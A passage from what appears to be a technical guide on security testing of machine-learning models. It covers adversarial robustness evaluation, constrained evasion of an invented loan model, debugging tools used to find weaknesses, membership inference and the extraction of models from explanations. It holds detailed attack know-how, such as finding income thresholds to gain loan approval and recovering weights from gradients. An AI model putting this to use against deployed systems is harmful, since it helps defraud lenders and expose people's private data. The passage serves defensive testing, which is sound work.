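DLR = −(*z*ᵧ − max *z*ᵢ) / (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎).

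The numerator compares the scores of the right class *y* and the highest-scoring wrong class *i*, and the denominator is the distance between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every raw score by 1,000 makes the network look almost certain and can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, but leaves this ratio unchanged. The ratio needs at least three classes, so this component cannot run unmodified on the two-outcome loan model.

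AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence, and an input counts as robust only if it withstands them all. Fragile networks take less computation to test because an input that fails one attack can skip the rest. In Scionis and colleagues' experiments with limits on the change to each pixel, AutoAttack used a total of 192 forward and backward passes per picture on a network that had no robust accuracy left, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8%.

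### Adapting the attack to the defence

Even a varied set of attacks can miss a weakness peculiar to one defence. One defence on RobustBench keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes in the picture change which signals are kept, which makes the gradient unreliable. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a network with this defence to 18.50%. Running the Square attack from 30 starting points and APGD-CE once more reduced it to 7.40%. A separate evaluation designed for this defence reduced the accuracy of another network that used it to 0.16%.

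Adapting the attack to the network has also changed which network ranks first. A network called MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 ranking on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but it contains a step that blocks useful gradients. When testers replaced that step with a smooth approximation, only while computing the gradient, the score fell to 73.10% and MeanSparse dropped to second place.

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues examined defences whose developers had already tried to tailor attacks to them, and still broke many of these defences. A developer who has spent months building a defence may not be the best person to find its weakness, so someone else should also test it.

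*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes an attack adapted to a specific defence. Wang defends an existing network by adding a module that classifies a picture by its distance from typical examples of each class. The module first picks the most likely class. Because that choice jumps when the picture changes slightly, Wang warns that standard gradient attacks would make the defence look better than it is. He therefore also attacks several stand-ins with usable gradients, including the original network without the module, and tests the resulting pictures on the full defence. This is more careful than relying on AutoAttack alone, though Wang designed both the defence and the attack.

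Some results should make a tester distrust a high robust accuracy:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| PGD finds no more errors than FGSM | Twenty steps with fresh gradients should do at least as well as one |
| Transfer or random search beats the gradient attack | An attacker with the parameters could have used the same inputs |
| A larger budget produces no more errors | It includes every change that the smaller budget allowed |
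| Some inputs survive an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class |
| The loss barely moves during the attack | The gradient may be zero or pointing in useless directions |
| The defence uses random numbers or runs an optimisation of its own for each input | RobustBench treats both as reasons for caution, because they interfere with standard attacks |

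Passing all of these checks doesn't prove that the model is robust, but failing any of them is a reason to change the attack before reporting a figure.

### The RobustBench leaders

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for them, and its organisers welcome adaptive evaluations from outsiders. In its main table, an attack can change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. In early April 2026 that table included these results, shown here with the corresponding results from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. Clean accuracy is accuracy without an attack.

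| Photographs | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest clean accuracy in the top ten | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Highest clean accuracy in the top ten | 85.21% | 38.72% |

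The undefended network classifies nearly 95% of ordinary pictures correctly, but none of the attacked ones. The CIFAR-10 leader's accuracy on ordinary pictures is only about one point lower, although its developers trained a much larger network and added 300 million synthetic pictures. An attacker can still make it misclassify about one in five of the pictures it otherwise classifies correctly. For the CIFAR-100 leader, the proportion is more than two in five.

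The top CIFAR-10 entry comes from a 2024 conference paper, and no later entry had beaten it by April 2026. The leaderboard results cover tiny photographs under one kind of change, so an owner can use them to judge whether a claimed robust accuracy is plausible, but not to predict how a different system will perform. A claim of 90% on CIFAR-10 under this budget would be far above anything on the leaderboard, and a tester should first suspect that the attack used to measure it was too weak.

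### Several budgets and several kinds of change

Nobody knows in advance that a real attacker will stop at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues argue that testers should report how robust accuracy falls as the budget grows. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that makes the model err on each input. If *d*(*x*) is the size of the smallest such change found for input *x*, the robustness curve is

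ρ(ε) = the share of inputs for which *d*(*x*) > ε.

Inputs that the model gets wrong without a change have a distance of zero. If four pictures have distances of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.08, the robust accuracy is 75% at ε = 0.005, 50% at 0.02 and 25% at 0.05. One set of distances gives the whole curve, so the tester doesn't have to run a new attack for each budget.

Curves for different models can cross. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks at ten budgets, each a limit on the straight-line distance between the original picture and the altered one. Seventeen moved at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Some of this movement may come from near-ties, since a small difference can move a network several places when many have similar scores. But the paper also includes pairs of curves that cross beyond the usual budget, so a buyer who looked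 only at results for that budget would choose the model that is weaker against larger attacks.

The way the test measures a change can matter even more than its size. Their strongest set of attacks left four CIFAR-10 networks with these robust accuracies at the usual budgets:

| Changes used in training | Limit on the total of all changes | Limit on straight-line distance | Limit on each value's change |
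|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every value | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| Limited total change | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Limited straight-line distance | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Large changes to a few pixels | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The network in the last row led their ranking for attacks that change only a few pixels, though it looks worthless here. An attacker can choose whichever kind of change works, so the tester should also report how many inputs the model still classifies correctly under every kind. Talluri cites a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues in which 16 models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the best of nine attacks.

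The sets of minimum-norm attacks are not always stronger than AutoAttack. Across 30 networks at the usual budgets, the largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on 29 when the limit was on straight-line distance, but on only 13 when the limit was on the change to each input value. The sets also rely entirely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't give faithful results for defences that mask their gradients. It makes sense to use the sets for the curve and keep a score-based attack such as Square as a check.

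Comparing curves can save some computing time when an owner wants to replace one model with another. A longer search may find smaller changes that still fool the model, so it can lower the model's measured curve but never raise it. If a candidate's curve after a short test is already below the current model's curve after a long one, the owner can reject the candidate without finishing the test.

### Which changes are possible in a table

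Limiting every value to the same ε makes some sense for pixels, which all have the same units. For loan applications it allows nonsense, such as 0.4 of a missed payment. A table also contains facts that the applicant can't alter, and facts that have to agree with one another. The tester should therefore replace the distance with a list of feasible changes and their costs:

find *x*′ in *F*(*x*), with *c*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *B*, such that *p*(*x*′) < 0.20.

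*F*(*x*) contains the applications that this person could submit, *c* is what the alterations would cost her, *B* is what she can spend, and *p* is the predicted probability of default. For the invented lender, some of the entries would be:

| Field | What the applicant can change | Cost to her | What it must agree with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Nothing, because the lender reads them from a credit file | – | – |
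| Existing debt | She can repay some of it | The money repaid | Credit file; ratio of debt to income |
| Stated income | Any amount the form accepts | None, unless someone asks for payslips | Ratio of debt to income |
| Years in the job | Whole years | None, unless someone calls her employer | Age |
| Years at the address | Whole years | None, unless someone checks | Age |
| Size of the loan | Any amount on offer | She gets less money | Monthly repayment |

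Repaying debt and asking for a smaller loan are not attacks, because both lower the lender's risk. The test plan's budget therefore covers only income and the two lengths of time. In the earlier linear example, an applicant who could falsify only her income would move her log-odds by 0.10 instead of 0.32.

The tester should alter the application form and run it through the lender's own preparation code, so that any fields calculated from others are updated too. If the model uses the ratio of debt to income, a tester who raises the income but leaves the old ratio in place is testing an application that could never reach the model. The tester should also check each consistency rule against real applications. If 3% of them break a rule, either the rule or the data is wrong.

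A rule that holds in the real world limits an attacker only if someone enforces it. Nobody aged 22 has been in the same job for 15 years, but if the form accepts that entry, an attacker can submit it. The tester should run the search once with every consistency rule and once with only the rules that the lender's system checks. Any additional approvals in the second run come from checks missing from the form, and adding those checks is usually easier than fixing the model.

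Research on constrained attacks has developed more slowly than research on attacks against image models. TabularBench, published in 2024, tests models for tabular data against attacks that must obey such rules. It covers neural networks, so its rankings are of limited use for a boosted-tree model such as the invented lender's.

### Running the test on the invented loan model

A tester can exhaustively test a boosted-tree model with three changeable fields. The score can change only at the trees' thresholds, so the tester lists those within an applicant's budget and tries one value from each interval between them. A typical declined applicant has 12 intervals for income and three choices for each of the two lengths of time, which gives 108 combinations. Scoring all of them for 1,000 declined applicants takes a few minutes. Unlike a gradient attack, this search will always find a successful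 change within the budget if one exists.

The tester also runs three weaker attacks for comparison. The budget is the one in the plan, with stated income up to 10% higher and up to two more years in the job and at the address. The invented results are:

| Attack | Applications per person | Declined applicants who gain approval |
|---|---|---|
| One random change within the budget | 1 | 2.2% |
| All three fields raised to the limit | 1 | 4.7% |
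| Best change according to the broker's surrogate | 1 | 5.8% |
| Every combination, on the model itself | Up to 108 | 8.4% |

The plan allowed at most 5%, so the loan model fails. With 1,000 applicants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 10%, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess.

A test that only raised all three fields to the limit would have given a result of 4.7%, and the model would have passed. A gradient attack built on the old logistic regression would make the same changes, because that model's predicted risk falls steadily as each field rises. The tree model's predicted risk sometimes rises instead. For some applicants, adding two years at the address puts them in a small group of past borrowers who happened to default more often, so their predicted risk is lower if they leave that field unchanged. A tester who relied on the old model's gradients would miss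 these applicants and approve the release.

The broker's surrogate predicted that 9.0% of the applicants would gain approval, and 5.8% did, so about two thirds of the attacks that worked on the surrogate also worked on the target. He could reach the full 8.4% only by testing many versions on the partner API. That would take about ten times his 10,000 queries for all 1,000 people, but he could easily do it for a few dozen paying clients.

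The tester then repeats the exhaustive search with different limits on income, and runs it on the old logistic regression and the applicants whom that model declined:

| Stated income may rise by up to | New model: declined applicants who gain approval | Old model: declined applicants who gain approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 7.6% |

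The new model would have passed with a 5% limit and looked slightly safer than the old one, but it is clearly worse with a 10% limit, because many of its trees have a threshold at an income of about 40,000 and many declined applicants state a little less. Sensitivity analysis can locate such thresholds by changing inputs systematically and recording how far the prediction moves.

The lender can check whether 10% was a sensible limit by asking a random sample of 200 recent applicants for payslips and comparing them with the incomes on their application forms. If many had overstated their income by 15%, the limit was too low, and more than 8.4% of declined applicants could get a loan by lying.

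## Using explanation and debugging tools to find weaknesses

The exhaustive search found that 8.4% of the invented lender's declined applicants could gain approval with small false statements, but it didn't identify which parts of the model made this possible. The explanation and debugging tools that Hall recommended in his 2019 article for O'Reilly can help find those parts, but an attacker can run many of the same tools through the interface. Hall warned that a patient attacker could learn more about a complicated model than its owner knows.

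Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues (2019), including Hall, added in the white paper *Warning Signs* that researchers publish many attacks in enough detail for a model's owner to repeat them. Hall, Curtis and Pandey (2023) developed the idea at book length in *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*.

All the tools below come from Hall's proposal except loss traces, which other researchers added later.

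| Tool | What the tester examines | Attack it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate decision tree | A few simple rules that reproduce most of the model's answers | Extraction, evasion |
| Response curves, a form of sensitivity analysis | How a prediction moves as one input changes | Evasion |
| Feature attribution | Each input's share of a prediction | Evasion |
| Residual analysis | Errors on training and held-out records, group by group | Membership inference, data poisoning |
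| Loss traces | How the loss on each record fell during training | Membership inference |
| Activation analysis | Which parts of the model the current inputs reach | Evasion, extraction |
| Benchmark model | Disagreements with a simpler, trusted model | Evasion, data poisoning |

### Rules that a user could learn

A surrogate decision tree has only a few splits, so a person can read it. Hall suggests checking how accurately the tree imitates the model, how many people fall into each of its leaves, and whether someone could use its rules to imitate an applicant the model scores favorably.

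For the invented loan model, the tester trains a tree with four leaves on the model's scores for the held-back borrowers, then sorts the 5,000 recent applications with it:

| Leaf | Applicants | Approved by the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| A missed payment in the past year | 500 | 15% |
| No missed payment, debt above half of income | 700 | 55% |
| No missed payment, less debt, stated income below 40,000 | 1,300 | 81% |
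| No missed payment, less debt, stated income of 40,000 or more | 2,500 | 99% |

If the tree declines everyone in the top row and approves the rest, it agrees with the model on 87% of decisions, which is not much better than the 80% from approving everybody. The last two rows are worrying because they differ only in a number that applicants type in themselves, and a broker with a few hundred client files could notice the step between them without a computer.

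A rule in the tree describes an average, so the tester has to try it on the real model. He takes the declined applicants in the third row whose income would reach 40,000 with an increase of at most 10%, makes only that change, and resubmits them to the test copy. The model approves 44 of them, or 4.4% of all declined applicants. The exhaustive search found 84 successful applicants, so the tester finds about half of them by using the rule.

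The model could still be easy to copy even if a tree imitated it badly. The broker's larger surrogate agreed with it on 96% of decisions. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* presents algorithms that reconstruct models that add the outputs of many trees, including boosted ones, with provably perfect fidelity, but these algorithms rely on more informative answers than a plain score.

### Small changes that swing a decision

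An individual response curve shows how the score of one applicant changes as the tester varies one field and leaves the others alone. If *f* is the model, the curve for applicant *i* is

*c*ᵢ(*v*) = *f*(applicant *i*'s record, with the chosen field set to *v*).

The average of these curves over all applicants is called partial dependence. It gives a quick impression of how much the model relies on a field, but opposite movements can cancel out. If two extra years at an address lower the risk by 0.04 for half of the applicants and raise it by 0.04 for the other half, the average curve is flat. The tester should plot the individual curves and look for ones that cross the approval limit after an easy change. An outsider can plot them too. A 20-point curve takes 20 queries, which would cost the broker $10.

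Hall (2019) published a worked example as a notebook, using records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan from 2005. He trained a boosted-tree model with XGBoost to predict from 23 inputs whether a customer would default the next month. He also constrained the model so that raising any one input could move the predicted risk in only one direction.

The most important input was the customer's latest repayment status. The average predicted risk was 0.176 for a status of 0, 0.261 for customers one month late and 0.557 for those two months late. It hardly rose for longer delays, partly because the data contained few customers more than two months late.

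The curve also showed a security problem. Leaving the repayment status field blank gave an average predicted risk of 0.165, lower than the 0.175 for customers who had paid on time. One 24-year-old customer who was two months late had a predicted risk of 0.595, which fell to 0.151 when her repayment status was left blank and everything else stayed the same. The next step is to check whether a blank can reach the model, for example through a failed lookup in another database. If it can, an attacker who causes that failure has an easy way to lower their predicted risk.

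Hall then searched 10,000 combinations of four inputs for the same customer, and the lowest risk he found was 0.027. This result is less alarming than it looks, because one of the combinations that produced it had her paying about 528,000 Taiwan dollars in a month on a card with a limit of 40,000. Hall tried only about ten values for each input, spaced evenly up to the largest payment in the data. Three quarters of customers had paid 5,006 or less in their latest payment, but the next value he tried after zero was about 105,700, so he never tested an ordinary payment. The exhaustive search of the loan model avoids this problem because it takes its values from the thresholds in the model's trees.

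The search was still useful because it found an interaction the curves had missed. Hall had concluded from the curves that repayment status probably did not interact strongly with other inputs. But the search found combinations of repayment status and payment amounts that had a strong joint effect, mostly in ranges where real customers are rare or impossible. Curves that vary one field at a time can't rule out such combinations.

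Hall also scored a million random records, in case a guided search had missed something. The code resets the random seed before filling each column, so every value in a record falls at the same point in its range. A record with a very high age also has a very high credit limit, very large bills and the longest payment delays. Apart from the blanks that Hall inserted in one version, all the records lie on a single line through the space of 23 inputs. Setting the seed once, before the loop over the columns, would avoid this.

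For the invented loan model, the tester draws response curves for the 1,000 declined applicants, varying the three fields that applicants can falsify and staying within the plan's budget.

| Field changed | Declined applicants who gain approval |
|---|---|
| Stated income | 57 |
| Years at the address | 7 |
| Years in the job | 4 |
| Any one of the three | 65 |
| Any combination (the exhaustive search) | 84 |

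Three people appear in two of the first three rows. A typical curve for income stays at 0.214 up to 39,999, drops to 0.187 at 40,000, and then stays flat for several thousand. The average curve falls by only 0.004 at the same point, because most applicants don't combine an income near the threshold with the other facts that make it matter. The curves find 65 of the 84 vulnerable applicants and identify the threshold responsible for most of them. The other 19 need two or more changes at once.

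### Reliance on inputs that users control

Feature attribution takes the difference between the model's prediction for one applicant and its average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. The most common method uses Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order.

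Suppose a model has only two inputs, debt and income, and an applicant's log-odds of default are 1.2 above average. If the calculation adds debt first, debt contributes 0.8 and income then contributes 0.4. If it adds income first, income contributes 0.2 and debt 1.0. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.9 for debt and 0.3 for income, and they always add up to the full 1.2. Twenty inputs have far too many orders to list, but a method called Tree SHAP uses the structure of the trees to make the calculation practical.

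For a security test, the tester adds up the sizes of the attributions over many applicants and checks how much of the total comes from fields that users fill in without proof. A model that relies mostly on unverified income is vulnerable, however accurate it is, because applicants can misstate their income. Hall used attributions differently in the notebook, to choose the four inputs for the search.

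A small attribution for an input is poor evidence that an attacker can't exploit it. Attribution describes the effect of an applicant's current value compared with the average applicant's, but evasion depends on what would happen if she changed it. Someone who states an income of 39,900 may have an attribution near zero for income because her income is close to average, yet stating 100 more could still get her the loan. A tester who uses attribution alone to choose which inputs to search could miss the field an attacker would use.

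### Groups that the model has memorised

A residual is the model's error on one record. Hall proposed residual analysis mainly to find poisoned data, for instance by looking for strange patterns in the predictions for employees or contractors. A tester can also use it to screen for membership leaks. The tester divides the borrowers into groups, computes each group's average log loss on the training records and on the held-out records, and looks for groups where the training loss is much lower.

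The overall gap is tiny for the invented loan model. The last column gives LiRA's results from the membership test, which scored half of the members.

| Group | Training records | Loss on training records | Loss on held-out records | Members that LiRA flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried workers | 14,000 | 0.140 | 0.143 | 43 of 7,000 |
| Self-employed | 5,400 | 0.204 | 0.212 | 65 of 2,700 |
| Seasonal workers | 600 | 0.230 | 0.345 | 42 of 300 |
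| All | 20,000 | 0.160 | 0.168 | 150 of 10,000 |

The gap for seasonal workers is 0.115, compared with 0.008 for everyone, and LiRA can identify 14% of them. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance unless the tester tried hundreds of groups before finding this one. The tester should choose the groups in advance or confirm the gap on a new random split.

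Group averages can miss exposed individuals. The gap for salaried workers is almost zero, yet LiRA flags 43 of them. A few people with unusual records, such as the defaulter with 20 years in the same job, barely change an average taken over thousands of ordinary borrowers.

A residual test can mislead when it changes customers' histories but keeps their real outcomes. In the notebook, Hall set every customer's repayment status to two months late and recalculated the errors. The average loss for customers who went on to pay their next bill rose from about 0.17 to 0.81, and he took this as a sign that the model relied too much on repayment status. But their errors would rise in any model that treats late payment as a sign of risk, including one that weights it correctly.

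### Loss traces recorded during training

The way the loss fell during training can sometimes separate easy records from memorised ones, even though the final loss doesn't. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained an image network and saved the loss on every picture after each epoch (one pass over the training data). The loss on a typical picture of a frog was low early in training. The loss on a picture of an oddly coloured frog stayed high until about epoch 70, then dropped to almost nothing.

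This pattern was checked against LiRA, a membership inference attack, on groups of about 100 pictures. LiRA identified 29% of the pictures whose loss was high early in training and near zero at the end, 12% of those whose loss stayed fairly high throughout, and about 5% of average pictures.

Their score for each record is the interquartile range of its trace,

score = *Q*₀.₇₅ − *Q*₀.₂₅,

where *Q*₀.₇₅ is the loss that the record exceeded in a quarter of the epochs and *Q*₀.₂₅ the loss it exceeded in three quarters of them. A picture that the network fits in the first few epochs spends nearly all of training at a low loss, so its score is close to zero. One that the network fits halfway through gets a high score.

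Pollock and colleagues then tested how well this score predicts which photographs a strong attack will identify. They trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and ran LiRA with 256 shadow models. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA identified 2,435 of the training photographs, or 9.7%. They ranked all 25,000 by several scores, took the top 250 from each ranking, and counted how many of those LiRA had identified. They repeated this on CIFAR-100 and on CINIC-10, a similar collection of photographs.

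| Ranking by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss trace | 92% | 97% | 94% |
| Final loss | 21% | 27% | 30% |
| Sensitivity of the output to small input changes | 20% | 23% | 30% |
| SHAP values | 13% | 18% | 23% |
| Random choice | 10% | 24% | 13% |

The bottom row is the share of all training pictures that LiRA identified. The loss trace performs far better than every other tool. SHAP values are barely better than random choice on CIFAR-10 and worse than random choice on CIFAR-100. They were not designed to find memorised records, but the result is a good reason not to use a debugging tool for an attack it has no clear connection with.

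Recording the loss traces adds very little training time. An epoch took 20.9 seconds without recording and 21.1 seconds with it, a difference within measurement error. If training randomly crops and flips the pictures, the tester may need an extra pass over the originals, which made an epoch about 20% longer. LiRA, by comparison, needed 256 complete training runs.

A top-250 list contains only some of the people at risk. The 250 highest-scoring pictures included about 9% of those that LiRA identified. The top 1,250 included 39%, and 76% of that longer list was correct. The ranking has no natural cut-off, so the owner can't tell from it whether 10 people are exposed or 2,000.

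Pollock and colleagues suggest that the average score could indicate the risk of a whole model, but their results only partly support this. Across datasets, attacks were more successful on models with higher averages. Among the three networks trained on CIFAR-10, however, choosing by lowest average would have ruled out the network least exposed to LiRA. That network had the highest average, 0.64, and an exposure of 5.4%, while the other two had averages of 0.37 and 0.46 and exposures of 8.6% and 9.7%.

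These tests all used image networks with more than 99% training accuracy, so the results may not carry over to tabular data. Boosted trees have no epochs, but the tester can build a trace from the finished model by adding up the first 10 trees, then the first 20, and so on. Only 5% of the invented lender's borrowers defaulted, so every defaulter would start with a loss of about 3.0. If a defaulter had many missed payments, the loss would fall a long way because the model has learned a general pattern, but the trace would look much like that of a memorised record. Ranking defaulters only against other defaulters would help a little. The lender already has LiRA results and should check the ranking against them before relying on it for the next model.

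Outsiders don't have the logs from the target's training run, but they can approximate them. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) describes an attack that distils the target into a new model and saves a copy of the new model after each epoch. The losses of these copies on a record form an approximate trace. The attacker does the same with a shadow model to get labelled traces to learn from. The owner's traces are easier to get and come from the real training run, which also makes them sensitive.

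### Odd inputs after release

Activation analysis compares the parts of the model that current inputs reach with the parts that the training data reached. In a tree model, the owner measures what share of the training data fell into each leaf. Hall's article gives the example of a leaf that held 0.1% of the training data and then receives 75% of the incoming records in an hour. In a neural network, the owner compares each neuron's average output on current inputs with its average output on the training data.

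The method can detect an attack only if it involves many applications. If the lender scores 500 applications a day, a leaf with 0.1% of the training data should receive one every two days. A dozen in one day would need an explanation, which could be an attack or an advertising campaign aimed at students. A single applicant who adds 3,000 to her income doesn't noticeably change any leaf's share.

A simple, trusted benchmark model can be used to flag individual applications. The owner scores each application with both the benchmark and the new model, and sends it to a person if the two disagree too much. The invented lender's old logistic regression disagrees with the new model on 9% of decisions. If both models approve the same share of applicants, half of those disagreements are applications that the new model approves and the old one would decline. To check these, the lender's staff would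 have to review about 225 of every 5,000 applications, most of them honest. An altered application that both models approve would still get through.

Before release, the tester can evaluate both methods by mixing the 84 successful altered applications into ordinary traffic and counting how many each method flags. Without that count, it is hard to infer much about attacks from how often a monitor raises alerts.

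### How far to trust an explanation

Pollock and colleagues made a rare direct comparison between debugging tools and a strong attack. Most other evidence concerns whether explanations reveal ordinary faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted known bugs in image classifiers and checked whether feature attributions exposed them.

Whether attributions revealed a bug depended on the type of bug. They could reveal that a classifier was relying on the background of a picture instead of the object, but they could not reliably identify training pictures with wrong labels. Some methods gave nearly the same explanation after the researchers randomized the weights in the network's upper layers, so those methods could hardly detect a fault there. Participants who were asked to judge models with the help of attributions mostly failed to identify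 the defective models from the attributions and relied on the models' predictions instead.

In the background test, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder case, where the person reading the explanation doesn't know what the misleading signal is. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur. Some attributions also pointed to a misleading signal that the model wasn't using. Testers are in this position whenever they look for a weakness that nobody has described yet. The experiments used images, and a table with 20 named columns is easier to read than a heat map over a photograph, but testers could still miss faults or raise false alarms.

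A dishonest supplier can make a model's explanations misleading. LIME, another popular attribution method, makes many altered copies of a record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The general-purpose version of SHAP also runs the model on artificial records. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier with a detector in front that recognises such records. The classifier applied a discriminatory rule to real people's records and a harmless rule to artificial ones, so the explanations attributed its decisions to the harmless inputs.

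This trick is mainly a concern for owners who bought the model as a closed product rather than training it themselves. They can compare pairs of real applicants who differ mainly in the suspect field, since the detector should treat both as real. Response curves are more vulnerable to the trick because many of their points are also artificial records.

### Constraints and regularisation

Explanation tools work better on simpler models, which Hall recommends partly for security. *Red-Teaming XGBoost*, a chapter of the 2023 O'Reilly book, sets up an exercise to test that advice by checking whether transparency and regularisation are adequate countermeasures to attacks. It compares a standard XGBoost model with one that has constraints and a strong L2 regularisation penalty. Readers attack the models first as outsiders, using extraction and adversarial examples, and then as insiders who poison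 the data or plant a backdoor.

Hall's 2019 notebook gives figures for a constrained model but not for an unconstrained version of it, so it can't show how much the constraints helped. The constraints held in every scenario Hall tried, but they didn't prevent the large falls in predicted risk. A constraint fixes the direction in which an input moves the score but doesn't limit how far the score moves. Hall points out that this predictability can even make a model easier to attack, since the attacker always knows which way to change an input.

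In the invented loan model, constraints would remove the cases where extra years at an address raise the predicted risk. The tester could then skip the exhaustive search, because raising all three fields to their limits would always be the best attack. The constraints might not change the threshold at 40,000.

The effect of L2 regularisation follows from the way XGBoost sets the value of a leaf:

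leaf value = −*G* / (*H* + λ).

*G* is the sum of the errors (predicted probability minus outcome) over the records in the leaf, *H* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the same records, and λ is the strength of the penalty. For borrowers with a predicted risk of 0.04, each record adds 0.0384 to *H*. The penalty shrinks the correction that the leaf would otherwise make by a factor of *H* / (*H* + λ):

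| Borrowers in the leaf | Correction kept at λ = 1 | Correction kept at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 92% |

A strong penalty therefore mostly shrinks the values of small leaves, where a tree model can memorise unusual people. It has little effect on a threshold that thousands of borrowers share. It should help more against membership inference than against evasion, but later trees can restore some of the correction the penalty removes, so the lender has to train both versions and attack them.

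### Screening and measuring

Feature attributions, residuals by group and loss traces can help the tester decide where to look for weaknesses. On image networks, loss traces do this well enough to be worth recording every time. If the tester finds nothing with these tools, they still have to run the attack, because the tools don't give a success rate for a stated attacker and budget that the owner can compare with a pass mark.

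Surrogates and response curves can measure weaknesses as well as find them. A surrogate's agreement with the target on unseen applications measures how well that copying method works, and an attacker could do at least that well. Response curves measure a weakness when the tester submits every feasible combination of changes to the real model, as the exhaustive search did. A lender who treated the tree's income rule as a measurement would have reported 4.4%, below the 5% limit, and released the model.

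## Explanations given to users as a source of leaks

A lender that refuses a loan usually owes the applicant a reason, and can easily produce one by running an explanation tool on her application and sending her the output. Because that output describes the model, someone who collects enough of these explanations learns more about the model than he could from the decisions alone. Some kinds of explanation also reveal whose records are in the training data.

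### What a refused applicant can ask for

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A short statement that her income is too low for the loan is enough, but the lender can't just tell her that her score was too low.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that providing a formula isn't enough, and added that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. This comes close to a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to an input would have changed the decision. *From Counterfactuals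 to Trees* also cites Article 13 of the EU AI Act, but that article covers what a system's supplier must tell the business using it, while Article 86 deals with the person affected.

None of these rules requires exact attributions or the nearest possible counterfactual, so the lender has some choice of format. Its lawyers should check the current rules before it redesigns the refusal letter.

### Gradients and attributions

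A gradient explanation reports how quickly the prediction changes with each input. For a logistic regression with weights **w** and predicted probability *p*, it is

gradient = *p*(1 − *p*) · **w**.

Suppose the invented lender's old logistic regression returns a score of 0.20 and a gradient of 0.0624 for missed payments. Dividing the gradient by 0.20 × 0.80 gives 0.39, the weight of a missed payment. The other 19 weights can be calculated the same way from the same answer, and the score then gives the intercept. An attacker therefore needs only one 50-cent quote, instead of the 21 needed without explanations.

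Feature attributions reveal nearly as much. On the log-odds scale, a field's Shapley value in a linear model is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If a debt of 30,000 has a Shapley value of −0.20 and a debt of 50,000 has one of +0.20, the weight is 0.02 per 1,000 and the average debt is 40,000. An attacker can work out all 20 weights from two quotes that differ in every field.

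Someone who knows the weight and the average, and sees an applicant's explanation but not her form, can also reverse the calculation to find her debt. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes earlier research that reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values on leading commercial machine-learning services.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the gradient attack to networks with one layer of ReLU neurons. As in Jagielski and colleagues' later attack, the attacker searches along a line of inputs for the point where a neuron switches on or off. Subtracting the gradient on one side of that point from the gradient on the other gives all of the neuron's weights at once, up to their sign. A few more queries settle the signs. For *h* neurons, the number of queries grows in proportion to *h* log *h*, regardless of the number of input features. Without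 gradients, it grows at least in proportion to *h* times the number of input features. The proof assumes that no neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the other neurons' weights, so with 20 input features it covers at most 20 neurons.

Milli and colleagues also trained copies of several networks to match the returned gradients. These are the approximate numbers of queries they needed:

| Target | With gradients | With predictions only |
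|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks trained on photographs, gradients cut the number of queries needed about tenfold. Each gradient contains one number per pixel, at least 784 in total, so the attacker needs fewer queries but not less data. Needing fewer queries still lets the attacker get around a query limit.

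The attacker doesn't need realistic inputs either. Using random noise as queries, an attacker could train a digit classifier to 84% accuracy with 10 gradients, compared with 71% with 10,000 predictions. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of each picture, a method called SmoothGrad, made almost no difference to the attack.

### Points on the decision boundary

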